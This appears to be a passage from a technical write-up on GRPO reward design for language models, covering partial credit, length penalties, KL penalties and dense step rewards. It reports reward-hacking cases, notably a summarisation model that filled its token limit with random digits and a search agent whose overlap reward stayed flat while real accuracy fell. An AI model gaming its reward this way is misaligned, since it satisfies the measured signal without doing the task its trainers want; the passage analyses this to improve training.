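If the correct answer is 40, a well-formatted answer of 36 has a closeness of 0.9 and earns 2.68. A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, but a wrong answer can earn a third of the full reward. On a word problem, the model may reach 36 through reasoning that has little to do with the solution.

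The model got the final number right on 35.9% of 660 test problems with the binary reward and 33.2% with the tiered one. Each reward was tested in only one run, and the 2.7-point gap is about one standard error. Three later runs that differed only in seed ranged from 36.1% to 40.0%, a wider spread than the gap. The experiment gives no sign that partial credit helped, but it does not establish that the binary reward was better.

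The post's headline improvement, from about 25% to 50%, came from a later run with the binary reward. That run used the whole training set of about 7,500 problems instead of 1,024, and trained for 1,000 steps. No equivalent run used the tiered reward, so the improvement does not show which reward is better.

The author also compared KL coefficients of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 in short runs, and 0.04 gave the best score, 37.4%. The author's explanation is that the stronger penalty kept the model close to its supervised starting point. With one run per value, random variation could again explain the ranking. The final run used 0.02 because of a copying mistake and still reached the highest accuracy.

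### A graded reward that became uniform

A graded reward can also lead to uniform groups. The author of *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 20-character summaries of Reddit posts. The reward was

r = −|20 − length in characters|,

with groups of eight, a limit of 256 tokens and β = 0.001. Within the first 1% of the data, the model had learned to fill the whole limit with random numbers. Every answer then had the same length, so every advantage was zero.

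The reward was based on characters, while the length limit was set in tokens. Ordinary English that fills 256 tokens has about 1,000 characters and would earn around −980, whereas 256 single-digit tokens have only 256 characters and would earn −236. Switching from long summaries to digits was probably an easy way to improve the reward. Once all eight answers contained only digits, the reward could no longer push the model towards shorter answers.

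From then on only the KL term acted, as it had on uniform groups in the multiplication runs. The divergence, which had risen as the answers turned into numbers, fell quickly and stayed near 0.05, while the reward remained flat. The penalty therefore made the policy more like the starting model without restoring its summaries.

One possible reason is that after the first few numbers in a long string of digits, the starting model would also assign a high probability to more numbers, so the later tokens add little to the divergence. If 0.05 is an average per token, the total for a 256-token answer is still about 13. The author suggests a stronger KL penalty, among other remedies, but reports only this one run.

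### Which length penalties cause collapse

Developers often shape rewards to make reasoning models write less. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, compared ways of doing this with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on mathematics. They trained with GRPO in groups of 16 for 1,200 steps. A correct answer earned a bonus for being short, with a weight of 0.3. In some runs the length of a wrong answer also affected its reward, with a weight called w here. (The paper uses the letter β for this weight, which is unrelated to the KL coefficient.)

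| Run | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| w = 0, one seed | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| w = 0, another seed | 59.6% | 591 |
| w = 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| w = 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| w = 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

All three runs with a length signal on wrong answers collapsed, as did one of the two without it (w = 0). This comparison alone is weak evidence, because if the signal made no difference, the one surviving run would still be among the two without it 40% of the time. Across all the methods evaluated, training collapsed in all eight cases with a continuous length signal on wrong answers, but in only one of the six where the method rewarded brevity only in correct answers or used a simple threshold. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, although the methods also differed in other ways. The scores measure true accuracy, so the drops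 are real losses in performance.

The paper's explanation has two problems. Its printed reward for a wrong answer, −w(1 − ℓ/L), where ℓ is the answer's length and L the length limit, penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, but the analysis uses −wℓ, which penalises long ones more. The paper also argues that advantages in all-fail groups grow without bound as the answers approach the same length. However, its own calculation for two answers gives advantages of +1 and −1 however small the difference in length, and no advantage in a group of 16 can exceed about 3.9.

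Normalisation could still explain why a tiny weight does so much damage. In an all-fail group, rewards differ only by length, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels w, so a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 0.10. The size of the brevity bonus cancels in the same way when every answer passes. If a model passed every problem 88% of the time, about 13% of its groups of 16 would be all-pass, and real problems vary in difficulty, which would raise that share. These groups could explain the collapse with w = 0, since they reward shortness at full strength even as accuracy begins to fall.

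Lee, Lee and colleagues' remedy is to give the bonus only to correct answers, measure it against the recent average length of those answers, and reduce it when accuracy falls. The model kept 88.4% accuracy with an average of 2,134 tokens, though accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. They list no KL coefficient among their training settings, so we cannot tell from these runs whether a penalty for moving away from the starting model would have prevented the collapse.

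### Cold starts and partial credit in practice

Verma describes a cold start in which the trainer gives partial credit, with a small reward for correct formatting and a larger one for a correct answer. If the model can format an answer but cannot solve the problem, the format reward climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays at zero, so the reward curve looks healthy even though the model is not learning to solve the problem. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from the gradient of such a reward, which favours formatting most on problems where correct answers are rare and the format is easy.

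Verma's remedy is to reward formatting only when the answer is correct. That removes the shortcut, but every failure again scores zero, so a group of answers that all fail gives no gradient. For hard problems, a later chapter recommends the opposite, a reward that rises gradually so that two wrong answers can receive different scores. The two recommendations are compatible only if the partial credit measures real progress. Overlap between a predicted and a correct region of an image comes close to measuring progress, while word overlap with a reference answer is easier to exploit.

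One of Verma's search agents was trained with a reward based on word overlap. The reward held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The training reward alone would not have shown this decline, so any comparison of shaped rewards needs a final test with the original pass-or-fail check.

The reward may also stay flat for a reason that shaping cannot fix. In Verma's first Countdown run, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every rollout before it reached an answer. With a limit of 1,024, only about 3% were cut off, and the reward rose to 2.96 out of roughly 3. Verma therefore advises checking for cut-off answers and faulty answer extraction before changing the reward.

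### The cost of judging every step

The most carefully controlled evidence concerns credit for individual steps, not for near misses. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) carried out 1,668 runs on six models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They fixed their main comparisons in advance, repeated them across seeds and measured accuracy on unseen mathematics problems. Their main recipe had no KL penalty.

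Their step reward scores segments of an answer the way VinePPO does in the star-graph experiments, with five cuts in each answer and four continuations from each cut. The score is a difference in potential Φ, where Φ is the estimated chance of success.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the step reward scored 1.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates. But the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates instead of 50 and finished 14.3 points ahead. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points ahead. Sampling one continuation from each cut instead of four narrowed the gap to 6.8 points at equal token counts.

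Giving the step reward too much weight also did harm. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of updates, a high weight lowered the score by 12.4 points. Entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58, and the divergence from the starting model was about 30 times that of runs with a low weight. Singh, Chen and colleagues checked the reward against independent samples and found that it still pointed in the right direction, so even a reward that does this can destabilise a policy if its weight is too high.

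They had more success by choosing training problems with a predicted success rate near one half. With the same number of tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Doubling the initial learning rate of ordinary GRPO came within half a point of the same result.
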